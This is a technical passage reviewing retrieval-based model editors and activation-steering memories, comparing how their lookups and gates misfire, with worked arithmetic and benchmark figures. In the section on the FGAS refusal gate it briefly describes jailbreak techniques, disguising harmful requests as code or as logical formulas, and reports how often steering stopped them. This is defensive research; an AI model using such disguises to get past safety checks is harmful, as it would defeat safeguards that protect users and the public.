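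The next table gives their results on LLaMA-3.1-8B. AlphaEdit, included for comparison, changes the model's weights and has no lookup.

| Editor | Dataset | Corrections | Corrected questions | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | zsRE | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| WISE | zsRE | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| AlphaEdit | zsRE | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| HoReN | zsRE | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
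| AlphaEdit | WikiBigEdit | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| HoReN | WikiBigEdit | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On zsRE the trade-off has almost disappeared at this scale. HoReN covers 0.93 of rephrasings, compared with 0.05 for GRACE, and loses only 0.01 on unrelated questions. But at 50,000 corrections, its score on unrelated questions fell to 0.89, while its score on rephrasings stayed above 0.91. Fang and colleagues argue that adding entries doesn't move existing borders, but each new key covers another region of the space, so an unrelated question is more likely to fall into one.

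WikiBigEdit is a harder test because its "unrelated" questions ask about related facts on the same subjects as the corrections. On this dataset, about 35% of HoReN's answer tokens on such questions differed from the original model's, and HoReN also missed more rephrasings. Fang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the dataset's more complicated sentences, but the similarity of the questions is probably a large part of the cause. A study by He and colleagues compared different kinds of question with a store of updated facts and found that questions about another attribute of the same subject were highly similar to the stored facts.

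If a correction changes who designed a building, a user may well ask next when it opened. A threshold loose enough to cover rewordings of the first question can easily cover the second too, and the editor then applies the correction where it shouldn't. Tests that use questions about unrelated subjects don't detect this error, so the good results on zsRE are a poor guide to how an editor would behave in a conversation about the corrected subject.

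Changing the type of key hasn't removed the problem either. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes an editor that finds its entries by n-grams, short sequences of tokens in the prompt. A new wording can activate the right entry if it shares an n-gram with the wordings used for editing, but a question about another fact can activate the same entry in the same way. After 2,000 corrections, the researchers asked the model 20,000 questions about unrelated facts. Of the questions it had answered correctly before editing and now got wrong, 92% had activated an updated entry. That doesn't prove that the entries caused the errors, since many questions that stayed correct may have activated updated entries too.

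He et al. propose having the language model make the final decision instead of relying on similarity. Their system stores the updated facts as text, retrieves the closest ones and has the language model identify which of them, if any, the question is about. Only a fact that passes this check goes into the prompt. The check can reject a fact about the building's designer when the question is about its opening date, much as MEMBRANE's extra model call discards entries that don't apply to a request. It requires another model call for each question, and it can't recover a fact that the search failed to retrieve.

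## Steering systems that pick a vector by nearest cluster or prototype

GRACE leaves most inputs alone because its corrections apply only within small radii. Most steering systems that search a store instead match every new input to the closest group of past activations or examples and add that group's vector. This vector suits the input better than one fixed vector for all inputs would, but the system usually also steers inputs that resemble nothing in the store.

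Five designs differ in what they compare and when. Dynamic Steering with Episodic Memory (DSEM; Do and colleagues) and Neural Procedural Memory (NPM; Zhao and colleagues) search individual past examples. *IDEEA* compares activations with cluster centres. SPS, from *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), matches partly finished reasoning to one of several regions. FGAS, from *Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026), uses two prototypes to decide whether to steer.

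| System | Key | Saved value | Similarity rule | When it looks | Can it decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEM | Example inputs and the openings of their answers | One vector per example | Cosine and shared words | Every few tokens | No |
| IDEEA | Cluster centres in each chosen attention head | A direction between two centres | Nearest centre, or best-aligned direction | At the latest token, in each chosen head | No |
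| SPS | Centres of regions of reasoning states | 4 to 8 vectors per region | Nearest centre, then a random draw | At the start of a reasoning step | Yes, if the model is confident |
| FGAS | A harmful and a benign prototype | One refusal vector | Difference between two cosines | Once per request | Yes, if the request looks benign |
| NPM | Embeddings of past tasks | Activations from good and bad behaviour | Eight most similar tasks | Once per task | No |

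### Why a nearest-cluster rule always returns something

For an activation $h$ and cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C$, the rule is

$$c^*=\arg\min_c\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert.$$

Some cluster is always nearest, so the rule returns a cluster for any $h$, however far away it is. Suppose the centres are at (0, 0) and (4, 0). An activation at (100, 3) is about 100 from the first and 96 from the second, so it gets the second cluster's vector, just as an activation at (4, 0) would. The rule needs a second condition before it can decline to choose a vector. A maximum distance would catch this case, but none of the five designs has one.

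*IDEEA* uses the simplest form of this rule. It records activations in individual attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens, for examples that show a concept, such as truthfulness, and examples that violate it. It keeps the heads where a simple classifier best tells the two kinds apart. In each of these heads, it splits both sets of activations into the same number of clusters, between two and six, and pairs every "bad" cluster with a "good" one. For each pair, it saves the direction found by subtracting the bad centre from the good centre.

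At run time, each head finds the good or bad centre nearest to its current activation and adds the direction from that centre's pair. It therefore pushes even an activation that is already close to a good centre. If the model was about to answer truthfully anyway, the intervention should not have fired, but the design makes this error unavoidable.

The other version of IDEEA picks the saved direction $v$ with the smallest component at right angles to the activation $a$:

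$$v^*=\arg\min_v\left\lVert v-\frac{v\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a\right\rVert.$$

The formula is meant to find the direction most aligned with the activation $a$, so that steering preserves more of the original meaning. But it favors vectors with a small component at right angles to $a$, and a vector pointing directly away from $a$ has no such component. With $a=(1,0)$, the formula ranks $(-2,\,0.1)$ above $(2,\,0.5)$, although the first points away from $a$. The pairing may make such cases rare, but the formula doesn't exclude them.

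### What choosing by input gains

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can be truthful by refusing to answer. Averaged over six models, the score rose by 34.2% with the best-aligned direction and by 28.5% with the nearest cluster. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which steers the same kind of heads but uses one fixed direction in each, raised it by 16.2%.

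Much of that average comes from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from a low 0.279 to 0.572 with the best-aligned direction. On the other five models, the average gain was 19.9%, compared with 6.2% for ITI. Choosing a direction for each input clearly helped IDEEA's own kind of steering. Spectral Editing of Activations, which treats every input alike, had an average gain of 21.4% on those five models, but one of the two versions of IDEEA had the best score on four of the six.

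The toxicity test is better evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the malicious prompts came from a different dataset than the directions. On Llama 3 8B, 74.0% of replies were safe without steering, 79.1% with ITI and 84.7% with nearest-cluster steering. A fixed method, adding a single feature from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into separate features), reached 91.7%.

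On Llama 2 7B, scores peaked at five or six clusters, but the researchers tried at most six in the main experiments, so more might help. The score fell on all six models, by 0.033 on average, when each input could combine its nearest good centre with its nearest bad centre instead of using a fixed pair. The pairing step favours pairs with similar directions, which probably also reduces the harm from choosing a neighbouring cluster by mistake.

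These experiments measure the quality of the final answers, not how often a head picks the wrong cluster. The right cluster would be hard to define because the clusters have no labels.

### A gate that checks something else

SPS can decline to steer, but it doesn't base that decision on distance from its stored examples. It helps a model that often repeats the same mistake across several attempts at a problem. Its builders ran the model on 200 mathematics problems. From the points where the model started a new reasoning step, they kept those where it was most uncertain about the next token, and had it write 32 possible next steps at each. GPT-5.6 then judged which steps made progress.

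Zhang and colleagues took the activation of each step that made progress and subtracted the average activation of the steps that did not. They grouped the starting points into eight or ten regions, depending on the model, and clustered the resulting directions within each region into four to eight vectors.

SPS acts only when the model's uncertainty is above the 80th percentile of its uncertainty on the calibration problems. It then finds the nearest region, picks one of that region's vectors at random and adds it until the reasoning step ends. SPS doesn't check whether any stored vector is relevant to the problem, so a model that is uncertain about an unfamiliar legal question would get a vector from mathematics.

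One ablation comes close to a direct test of wrong entries. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the regions, so that the model received vectors meant for other reasoning states. Across nine benchmarks, this lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average Pass@4 (the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts) by 5.04%, more than removing any other component did.

The paper separately reports average scores of 63.1 without steering and 70.1 with SPS, so a 5.04% drop leaves about 66.5. Roughly half of the gain remained even though the vectors came from the wrong regions. Matching matters, but part of the benefit seems to come from pushing the model in some useful direction whenever it is uncertain. The ablations don't include random vectors, which would have shown whether the direction needs to be useful at all, since any disturbance could make the four attempts more varied. The benchmarks are also small.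 Three of the nine have only 30 problems each, and solving one more of those problems raises the overall average by 0.37 points.

The store also helped outside mathematics, though less. On Qwen3-1.7B, average Pass@4 rose by 8.6 points on the six mathematics benchmarks and by 3.8 on tests of science, programming and common sense. Its lead over LED, the strongest rival method on average, was 4.7 points in mathematics and 1.2 on the other tests. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far the new reasoning states were from the mathematical regions, so poor matches are only one possible reason for the smaller gain.

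Results improved as the number of calibration problems rose from 50 to 200, then levelled off. This suggests that 200 problems cover the common situations in the benchmarks, but it gives little evidence about rarer ones. The shuffling test shows how much wrong entries harm results, but it is not known how often SPS picks a wrong region in normal use.

### A gate built from two prototypes

FGAS is the only one of the five whose similarity rule can itself return "do nothing". Its store started as 505 harmful requests and 505 ordinary ones. For each request, Luo and colleagues averaged the outputs of one layer's feed-forward network over all tokens. They subtracted the overall mean, kept the 96 directions in which the requests varied most, and averaged each class to get a harmful prototype $\mu_h$ and a benign prototype $\mu_b$. For a new request $q$ that has gone through the same steps, FGAS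 adds a refusal vector if

$$\cos(q,\mu_h)-\cos(q,\mu_b)\ge\theta.$$

This looks like a comparison with two separate examples, but it isn't. Both classes have 505 members and the coordinates start from their joint mean, so the two prototypes must cancel, which means $\mu_b=-\mu_h$. The second cosine is then always the negative of the first, and the rule reduces to

$$\cos(q,\mu_h)\ge\theta/2.$$

For Qwen3-8B the threshold $\theta$ was 0.01, so the gate opens when the request is within 89.7 degrees of the harmful prototype, which splits the space almost exactly in half. A request unlike all 1,010 stored ones still falls on one side or the other, as with KCD's comparison of two distances. In 96 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is typically within about six degrees of a right angle to any other. A request unrelated to either class may therefore land near the border, where small changes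 in wording could determine whether the gate opens.

Luo and colleagues varied the threshold from −0.01 to 0.03 and report that the results hardly changed. They infer a wide margin between the classes, but this range moves the border by little more than one degree, so the test shows only that few of their requests were that close to the border.

The results are strong. The next table compares FGAS with CAST, the older method that uses one condition vector. "Attacks stopped" is an average across five kinds of jailbreak, and "usefulness" is an average across four tests on harmless requests.

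| Model | Attacks stopped: unsteered | CAST | FGAS | Usefulness: unsteered | CAST | FGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-mini | 66.4% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 83.3% | 74.8% | 81.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.0% | 98.6% | 97.4% | 82.9% | 60.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 92.2% | 98.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% | 87.4% |

CAST's low usefulness on Gemma comes mostly from school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 84.7% to 24.7%. With FGAS it was 84.3%.

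The paper doesn't report how often the gate decided wrongly, but some errors can be inferred. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a request that FGAS left alone should have received the same answer as before. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the share of answers that beat a reference model's fell by 4 to 4.5 points on all three models. Unless the model judging the answers was inconsistent, the gate must have fired wrongly on at least that share of these harmless requests. On Phi4-mini, compliance with requests that only sound dangerous also fell, from 90% to 86%. Accuracy on the knowledge and mathematics tests changed by at most 1.2 points.

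### How an early error can affect later lookups

FGAS makes one decision per reply, so a wrong decision affects the whole reply but can't cause another. In systems that look up vectors repeatedly, a poor vector changes the text used in the next query, which may then retrieve another poor vector. None of the papers measures this effect directly, so this inference rests on how the systems work.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose a lookup goes wrong 5% of the time after a correct one, and 90% of the time after a wrong one. In a long reply the share of wrong lookups $p$ settles where

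$$p=0.05\,(1-p)+0.9\,p,$$

which gives $p=1/3$. If the second figure were 30%, $p$ would be under 7%. Someone who tested single lookups on correct text would find a 5% error rate in both cases. What matters in a long reply is how quickly the system recovers.

DSEM, a method by Do and colleagues, looks up a new vector every few tokens, but its design limits the damage. It stores pairs of sentences, such as an informal sentence and its formal rewrite. The vector for a pair is the rewrite's activation minus the original's. DSEM also stores the first 4, 8, 12 and so on tokens of each rewrite.

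1. Rank the stored originals twice, by cosine similarity and by shared words, and combine the two rankings to choose the nearest pairs.
2. Average those pairs' vectors, blend the result with a global vector, and generate four tokens.
3. Compare the reply so far with the stored openings of the same pairs, and average the vectors of the closest openings.
4. Blend again, generate four more tokens and return to step 3.

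All the openings from one pair share that pair's vector, so later lookups can only change the weight of each original neighbour. An error in the text can't lead the search into a distant part of the store, but if step 1 chose the wrong neighbours, later steps can't replace them. The paper's equation and pseudocode swap the averages that its description gives for steps 2 and 3. If code followed them, the vector would stop depending on the reply after the first four tokens.

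The experiments give little reason to think frequent lookups matter much. On Gemma with 10 stored pairs, 96.4% of rewrites in one dataset counted as formal with a lookup every 2 tokens, and 97.2% with one every 32. In another dataset, the figures were 95.2% and 97.2%. The rewrites are single sentences, so 32 tokens probably covers most of each one. Similarity to the reference rewrites was higher with more frequent lookups, but by less than 0.2 points.

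Choosing vectors for each input helped. With 100 stored pairs, 85.0% of Llama 2's rewrites in the first dataset were formal, compared with 69.4% for a single global vector. In a test of removing toxic language, 15.7% of its rewrites remained toxic, compared with 18.4% with the global vector. But the global vector did slightly better on toxicity with the larger Falcon-11B and 100 stored pairs.

In SPS, an error can affect later lookups only through the text the model generates. SPS reads its key at the same layer where it adds the vector, and in this kind of model a layer's activations depend on lower layers and earlier tokens, so the added vector changes only what comes after that layer. Errors spread more easily in IDEEA because it steers many heads at different depths. Steering an early layer changes the input to later heads, even before the model produces another token. The paper lists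 this drift away from the activations used for clustering as a limitation and leaves measuring it to future work.

Jumle's steering memory breaks this loop by running the model twice. The first pass computes all keys and gates without steering, and the second adds the vectors, so an added vector can't open or close its own gate. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) combines steering with backtracking, which lets a system return to an earlier point and replace tokens instead of building on them.

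### When neighbours disagree

DSEM averages its neighbours' vectors, which assumes that they point in roughly the same direction. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector makes replies longer and the second makes them more polite. A new request is equally close to two stored examples, with the vectors

$$v_1=(1,\,0.1),\qquad v_2=(-1,\,0.1),\qquad \tfrac12(v_1+v_2)=(0,\,0.1).$$

The average is about a tenth as long as either vector, so the model is barely steered even though the lookup found two close matches. If the system rescales the average to length 1, the result is (0, 1), which pushes the model strongly towards politeness even though politeness is only a minor part of both examples. Such pairs can arise when two users want opposite things, or when one user's preference reverses.

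A distance gate won't detect the problem, because both matches are good. DSEM's uncertainty weight won't either, because it depends on the distances to the neighbours and not on whether their vectors agree. With two neighbours at different distances, the weight is always 0.5. In this example, the memory would contribute a vector of length 0.05, and the global vector's contribution would be reduced from length 1 to 0.5, so the result would be almost entirely the global vector.

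NPM avoids the cancellation by taking the first principal component, the axis along which the retrieved activations differ most. For the two vectors above, that axis is the first coordinate. But the sign of an axis is arbitrary, so the software needs some other way to choose between longer and shorter replies, and either choice is wrong for one of the examples. SPS clusters the directions within each region and samples one, so it can keep both of two opposite vectors as options. This suits a system that makes several attempts at a problem and needs only one good draw, but for a single reply, chance would determine which vector is used.

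Retrieving more examples can reduce random noise, but it also brings in conflicting examples. As Zhao and colleagues pooled more examples, features of general behaviour, such as basic exploration, kept getting stronger. Features tied to particular tasks, such as searching cabinets systematically, peaked at a moderate pool size and then weakened. For DSEM on Llama 2, 9 neighbours worked best for removing toxicity and 15 or 20 for formality, so there may be no single number that works well for every task.

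A larger store also helps because it makes close matches more likely. With Llama 2, raising the number of stored pairs from 10 to 100 increased the formal share in the first dataset from 66.0% to 85.0%. With Gemma, going from 100 to 1,000 pairs raised it only from 97.8% to 98.9%, and similarity to the reference rewrites fell slightly. Gemma had little room left to improve, so its results are weak evidence about how far larger stores can help.

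### Why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Even a correct lookup doesn't guarantee the intended effect. Luo and colleagues varied the strength of FGAS's refusal vector on Qwen3-8B. A strength of 0.5 stopped CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code, but LogiBreak, which rewrites them as logical formulas, required at least 1. The gate reads layer 16 and the steering acts at layer 21, so changing the strength couldn't have changed which prompts the gate selected. The difference therefore comes from how the two kinds of prompt responded to the same vector. LogiBreak prompts that were steered at 0.5 and still got harmful answers were cases of wrong effect.

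An activation's starting point may explain part of this variation. In one of Llama 2's attention heads, *IDEEA*'s plots show truthful examples in several groups, and adding one fixed direction to the untruthful examples moves them into only part of the region those groups occupy. The researchers suspect that a fixed direction tends to push the model towards the truthful reply it produces most easily, which for a chat model is often "I have no comment". On Llama 2 7B, refusals made up 31% of answers with ITI, 14% with the nearest cluster and 8% with the best-aligned direction. But Spectral Editing of Activations, which doesn't choose a different edit for each input, also had 8%, so cluster selection isn't the only way to reduce refusals.

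The effect also varies between tasks. With Qwen3-8B as an agent, a fixed vector made by contrastive activation addition raised success on household tasks from 39.6% to 47.0%, but cut the average score on online shopping from 46.3 to 20.7. NPM's retrieved vectors raised both, to 56.7% and 48.2. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, NPM raised household success by almost 10 points, but the score on science experiments barely changed, from 18.4 to 18.2.

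The right vector may also change during a long task. An agent may need to search at first and put an object down later, but NPM adds the same vector throughout. At each token, NPM uses the largest steering strength that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close enough to their unsteered values. This limit reduces the damage from steering too strongly, but it can't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction.

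## A steering memory that finds the right entry and does the wrong thing

Neural Procedural Memory stores an agent's skills as steering vectors but leaves facts and preferences about the user to text. In October 2026, Jumle tested whether steering vectors could store those too. For example, a user might say "I can't stand jazz music" on Monday and ask on Friday, in a new conversation, what to listen to while cooking. The lookup that selects a stored vector rarely triggered on unrelated prompts. But when it triggered on the right ones, the assistant often repeated a single word instead of stating the stored fact, and some versions of the memory led it to recommend jazz.

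### From a sentence to a stored vector

Each entry starts with an experience, such as the sentence about jazz, followed by an ordinary request, such as "I want to discover some new music." The model processes the request twice, once after the experience and once after a reference text or with nothing before it. The difference between the two runs is the saved intervention, which Jumle calls a shift:

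$$\Delta=\sum_{t\in f}w_t\,\big(h_t^{\text{with}}-h_t^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $f$ is the set of tokens in the request and $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are larger where the model is less certain about the next token. Each experience gets three requests, and the memory repeats the procedure at three late layers.

The key describes the request alone:

$$k=\mathrm{norm}\Big(\frac{1}{|f|}\sum_{t\in f}W^\top(h_t-\mu)\Big).$$

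These activations come from a run without the experience, $\mu$ is the average activation over 100 generic prompts and their continuations, and norm scales the result to length 1. The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, as the next part explains. In a later conversation, the system computes a query $q$ the same way from the user's text so far and changes the activations by

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,g\,Mq,\qquad g=1\ \text{if}\ \max_j\cos(q,k_j)>\theta,\ \text{otherwise}\ 0.$$

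The strength $\alpha$ is set by hand. The matrix $M$ maps each stored key to its shift. With a single entry, $Mq$ is the shift multiplied by the cosine between the query and the key, so a weaker match gives a smaller shift.

Jumle ran the memory on two Qwen3.5 models with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B). The 41 test items were 12 facts, 15 broad preferences or circumstances such as being vegetarian or having a tight budget, 8 dislikes, and 6 specific preferences such as a favourite genre. Jumle pre-registered the study, fixing the claims and the rules for judging them before running it. Qwen3.5-9B labelled the replies. For preferences, a coherent reply scored +1 if its recommendations suited the user and −1 if they went against the user's wishes. All other replies scored 0.

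### Keys that all look alike

Activations from unrelated texts often share a few very large components, which make them all look similar. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.997 between GPT-2's vectors for randomly sampled text. After whitening, the average was close to zero.

A single token can cause the problem. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged activations over tokens and got a similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, because one early token dominated the average. Similarity also depends on which vectors are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested ten sentences on subjects from cats to quantum mechanics in a Mamba model, a type of network that carries a running state through the text. The sentences'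 average similarity was 0.9999 using the model's final internal states, but 0.453 using the average of its token outputs.

Whitening removes the shared average and then evens out the variation. Suppose two requests have activations (110, 1) and (110, −1), and activations on generic text average (100, 0), with standard deviations of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second.

| Step | First request | Second request | Cosine |
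|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | (110, 1) | (110, −1) | 0.9998 |
| Subtract the average | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.980 |
| Divide by the standard deviations | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

In a real model the directions of greatest variation don't line up with the coordinates, so Jumle first finds the 256 directions in which the generic activations vary most. With these as the columns of $U$, and the variances along them in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$,

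$$W=U\,(\Lambda+0.01\,\bar\lambda I)^{-1/2}.$$

The small added term, in which $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance, keeps the system from greatly magnifying directions that hardly vary.

In an early experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a memory with unwhitened keys taken from single tokens fired on unrelated prompts. When Jumle switched to whitened keys averaged over tokens and calibrated the threshold, replies to unrelated prompts stayed the same. Because these three changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from whitening.

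### A gate set on ordinary text

Jumle set the threshold $\theta$, the 95th percentile mentioned in the first section, separately for each item and layer. About 5% of the generic prompts would therefore open the gate at a given layer, regardless of key quality. If related requests matched no better than generic ones, only about 5% of them would open it too, and the memory would miss the rest. With this kind of threshold, whitening mainly helps the memory avoid missing related requests.

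On the unrelated prompts, the gate opened at least once in 3.5% of cases on the 2B model and 4.0% on the 9B. Even at a strength of 2, only 1.6% and 1.8% of replies changed, so more than half of these wrong openings had no effect. But nearly all replies changed when Jumle forced the gate open, so the vectors can disrupt unrelated conversations, and the gate provides nearly all the protection against this.

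But the unrelated prompts don't test near misses. A user who dislikes jazz might ask for a present for a friend who loves it, and the gate could well open on that request.

### Facts that come back as one word

Jumle tested each fact with two prompts that required it without asking for it, such as a request for a birthday message to the user's sister. When the user had stated the fact in the same conversation, the 2B model used it properly in 96% of replies and the 9B model in 98%. With the steering memory instead, those figures were at most 15% and 12%.

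Those best results came at a strength of 1. At lower strengths, the models usually answered that they didn't know. At 2, 89% and 86% of replies mentioned the fact without using it properly, mostly by repeating words in a loop. When asked for the name of a dog called Pepper, the 9B model answered "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" and kept going. The models also couldn't reason from a stored fact. Without the memory, they answered "no" to every yes/no question about the facts, which scored 50% because "no" was correct for half of them. Stating the facts in the conversation raised accuracy to 94%, but the memory didn't raise it at any strength.

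Jumle attributes the failure to the shift being a fixed average. When a fact is in the conversation, the model attends to it at each new token and retrieves what the current question requires. The memory instead adds one vector, averaged over a few earlier requests, at every token while the gate is open, so it preserves only the part of the effect that is the same for every question.

Suppose, as a simplification, that stating the dog's name raises the score of "Pepper" by 30 at the one token where the name belongs and by 0 at 29 others. Averaging gives an increase of 1 at every token, which is too weak to produce the name. Multiplying the average by 30 restores the full increase where the name belongs but also applies it at the 29 other tokens, so the model repeats the name.

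Two other results fit this account. When Jumle passed the stored shifts directly to the output layer, the fact's word ranked about 70,000th among some 248,000 tokens halfway through the network and reached the top 10 only near the end. The shift seems to hold the word to say rather than knowledge about a dog. In a separate experiment on seven facts and two small models, Jumle ran the same prompt with two different names and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying the activation at the name's position completely transferred the model's preference for that name, while copying the one at "dog" in the question transferred none of it. The model evidently retrieves the name from the position where the user stated it, which a later conversation doesn't contain.

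Jumle presents the account as an interpretation, not a proof. It applies only to averaged shifts that act at every token, so it doesn't cover GRACE, the model editor described earlier. GRACE successfully stores facts in activations by training each saved vector to produce the right answer and inserting it at the last token of the prompt.

### Preferences that need the right strength

A broad preference should suit a fixed average better, since being vegetarian matters in much the same way for any question about food. At a strength of 1, steering with the broad preferences raised the score by 0.20 on the 2B model and 0.11 on the 9B, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the user stated them in the conversation. At a strength of 2, the judge rated 61% and 41% of replies incoherent, up from 14% and 3% without the memory. At 3, most were incoherent. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned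 Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) reports a similar trade-off between expression and coherence for vectors that control writing style.

The pre-registered claim required a gain at strengths of both 1 and 2 and a clear difference from every control. It failed on both models. Jumle then had four other language models relabel all 34,200 replies. Three of the four came from other developers (gpt-oss-20B, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B). The claim passed under a majority vote of those three, with gains of 0.36 and 0.28 at a strength of 2.

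That vote only weakly supports the claim. None of the three judges confirmed it individually, although voting can average out random errors. Llama-3.1-8B also failed a basic check, because 48% of the replies it labelled as using a fact didn't contain the fact. Jumle excluded its verdicts from the conclusions, but a vote of three outside judges has to include it. The safest reading is that broad preferences carry over to some extent, and that the size of the effect depends on how strictly the judge treats odd replies. Specific preferences, such as a favourite genre, barely moved the score at any strength.

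### How a dislike becomes a recommendation

Subtraction removes whatever the experience and the reference have in common. For the experience "I can't stand jazz music", Jumle compared subtracting the opposite statement ("I'm a huge jazz fan"), subtracting the average of eight alternatives such as "I can't stand rock music", and subtracting nothing.

A small model with two coordinates shows why the choice matters. The first coordinate measures how strongly a text brings jazz to mind, and the second measures how favourable its attitude is. The jazz sentence is (3, −1), its opposite is (3, 1), the average alternative is (0, −1) and no text is (0, 0). Suppose the pull towards recommending jazz is the sum of the two coordinates.

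| Reference | What remains | Pull towards jazz in the model | Measured change in score, 2B | Measured change, 9B | What the 9B model suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | (0, −2) | −2 | +0.23 | +0.25 | lo-fi beats |
| Alternatives | (3, 0) | +3 | −0.38 | −0.37 | Miles Davis, Bill Evans or Chet Baker |
| Nothing | (3, −1) | +2 | −0.25 | −0.31 | upbeat jazz, funk or classic rock |

The measured changes are averages over all the dislikes at a strength of 1. A positive number means the replies avoided what the user dislikes. Each suggestion is a single reply to the question about music for cooking. Because the alternatives share the attitude, subtracting them removes it and leaves jazz. Without subtraction, both remain, but the topic outweighs the attitude.

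For someone who loves jazz, the same arithmetic gives pulls of +2, +3 and +4, so every reference works. Jumle also found that all three references pointed the right way for positively stated preferences. A developer who tested only likes would not see the reversal.

This is an unusually clear example of a wrong effect, because a retrieval error can't explain why the replies differ. The key comes from a run without the experience, so all three versions have the same key and gate, and only the saved vector differs.

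The main weakness is that the test used only 8 dislikes, or 7 on the 2B model, where a pre-registered rule removed one because even stating it in the conversation had too little effect. With the alternatives subtracted, though, the score fell for every item on both models. With nothing subtracted, it fell for 5 of 7 items on the 2B model and 7 of 8 on the other. The evidence that subtracting the opposite works is weaker, since the 95% intervals for those gains start at 0.05 and 0.02. The judges agreed more here than on broad preferences. gpt-oss and Gemma confirmed the reversal, and a larger Qwen model agreed on every direction, although its interval for the version with nothing subtracted touched zero. No person checked the labels, because Jumle didn't carry out the planned human audit.

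Jumle attributes the reversal to weak encoding of negation, citing research from 2023. Newer work suggests that models do encode negation but that other processes can override it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as a request for an animal that is not an amphibian. The models preferred the right answer only 45% to 58% of the time. But adding "not" moved their preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, and disabling attention from a middle or late layer onwards raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%.

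Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, steered Qwen3.5-9B, the larger of Jumle's two models, as it translated English sentences. They subtracted the activations of positive sentences from those of matched negative ones and averaged the differences to get a vector. Adding this vector inserted a negation in 98% of cases, and subtracting it removed one in 93%. Random vectors typically did neither. The version of Jumle's memory that worked also used subtraction of matched opposites. However, Jumle's memory acts in roughly the last fifth of the network, whereas Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues steered between 10% and 55% of the way through. An earlier layer might preserve the attitude better, but Jumle's main comparison of references didn't include one.

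Subtracting the opposite also requires someone to write it. Jumle reports that opposites written by a larger model reproduce the effect. Storing the topic and the attitude separately also works if the system is already told whether the user likes or dislikes the topic. Detecting this automatically is still an open problem.

### What the controls isolate

Besides forcing the gate open, Jumle ran three controls. The first sent a random vector, as long as the item's real shift, through the item's own gate to test whether any push of that size at that moment would have the same effect. The second kept the gate but swapped in a different item's shift, a deliberate wrong entry, to test whether the particular content matters. The third used a memory written from a neutral sentence to check for side effects of the writing procedure.

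For facts, none of the three ever produced the right word, so the loops came from the stored content. For broad preferences, the random vector's gain was close to zero, but under the original judge the difference between it and the real memory could have been due to chance. Jumle also ran the controls only at a strength of 2, where many replies had already broken down, and not at 1, where the memory worked best. This affects the results for dislikes less, because the three references act as controls for one another.

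Testing a steering memory with another entry's vectors can show how much of the benefit depends on using the right entry, which a test with random vectors can't. *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps each fact as a text note in the prompt and uses steering vectors only to make the model follow the note or ignore it. On Qwen3-8B, its combined score for using notes correctly and leaving other answers alone was 0.811 with text only, 0.816 with random vectors, 0.875 with vectors from a different note, and 0.919 with each note's own vectors. The different note's vectors gave about 60% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from a general effect that the vectors share.

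*UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for steering by a user's preferences, compares each user's vector with its negative. This control would reveal a reversed dislike, because the negative would work better than the stored vector.

### Missed firings and crowded stores

Jumle doesn't report how often the gate opened on related prompts, so the study doesn't measure missed firing directly. At a strength of 2, though, at least 89% and 86% of replies to the prompts that needed a fact mentioned it, which required an open gate. The gate therefore failed to open for at most 11% and 14% of those replies.

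Estimates of how often the gate opened are much less precise for broad preferences. Every condition used the same random draws, so a reply would have stayed the same if the gate was closed. The rise in incoherent replies therefore means the gate opened for at least 47% of replies on the 2B model and 38% on the 9B, but it may have stayed closed for many of the others. Preferences related to coeliac disease, lactose intolerance and having young children had no visible effect. Either the gate stayed closed or the vectors were too weak, and the published results don't show which.

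Zhao, Pu and colleagues set their thresholds halfway between the weakest match that should open the gate and the strongest that should not. With 300 stored notes, the share of unrelated answers that stayed correct rose from 64.9% with keyword search to 96.9%, while accuracy on rephrased questions fell by only about a point. But on LongMemEval, a test built from long conversations, only 68 of 128 questions matched any key, because users rarely repeated the exact name of the subject. The system answered 39 of the 128 correctly, compared with 96 for keyword search. A later version compares meanings and always lets the best candidate through. This prevents such misses, but the system can no longer reject every candidate.

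*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes the reverse of Jumle's calibration. It sets the gate using only the kind of prompts that should be steered, so that a chosen share of them gets the full effect. This limits how often the gate fails to fire when it should, but not how often it fires when it shouldn't.

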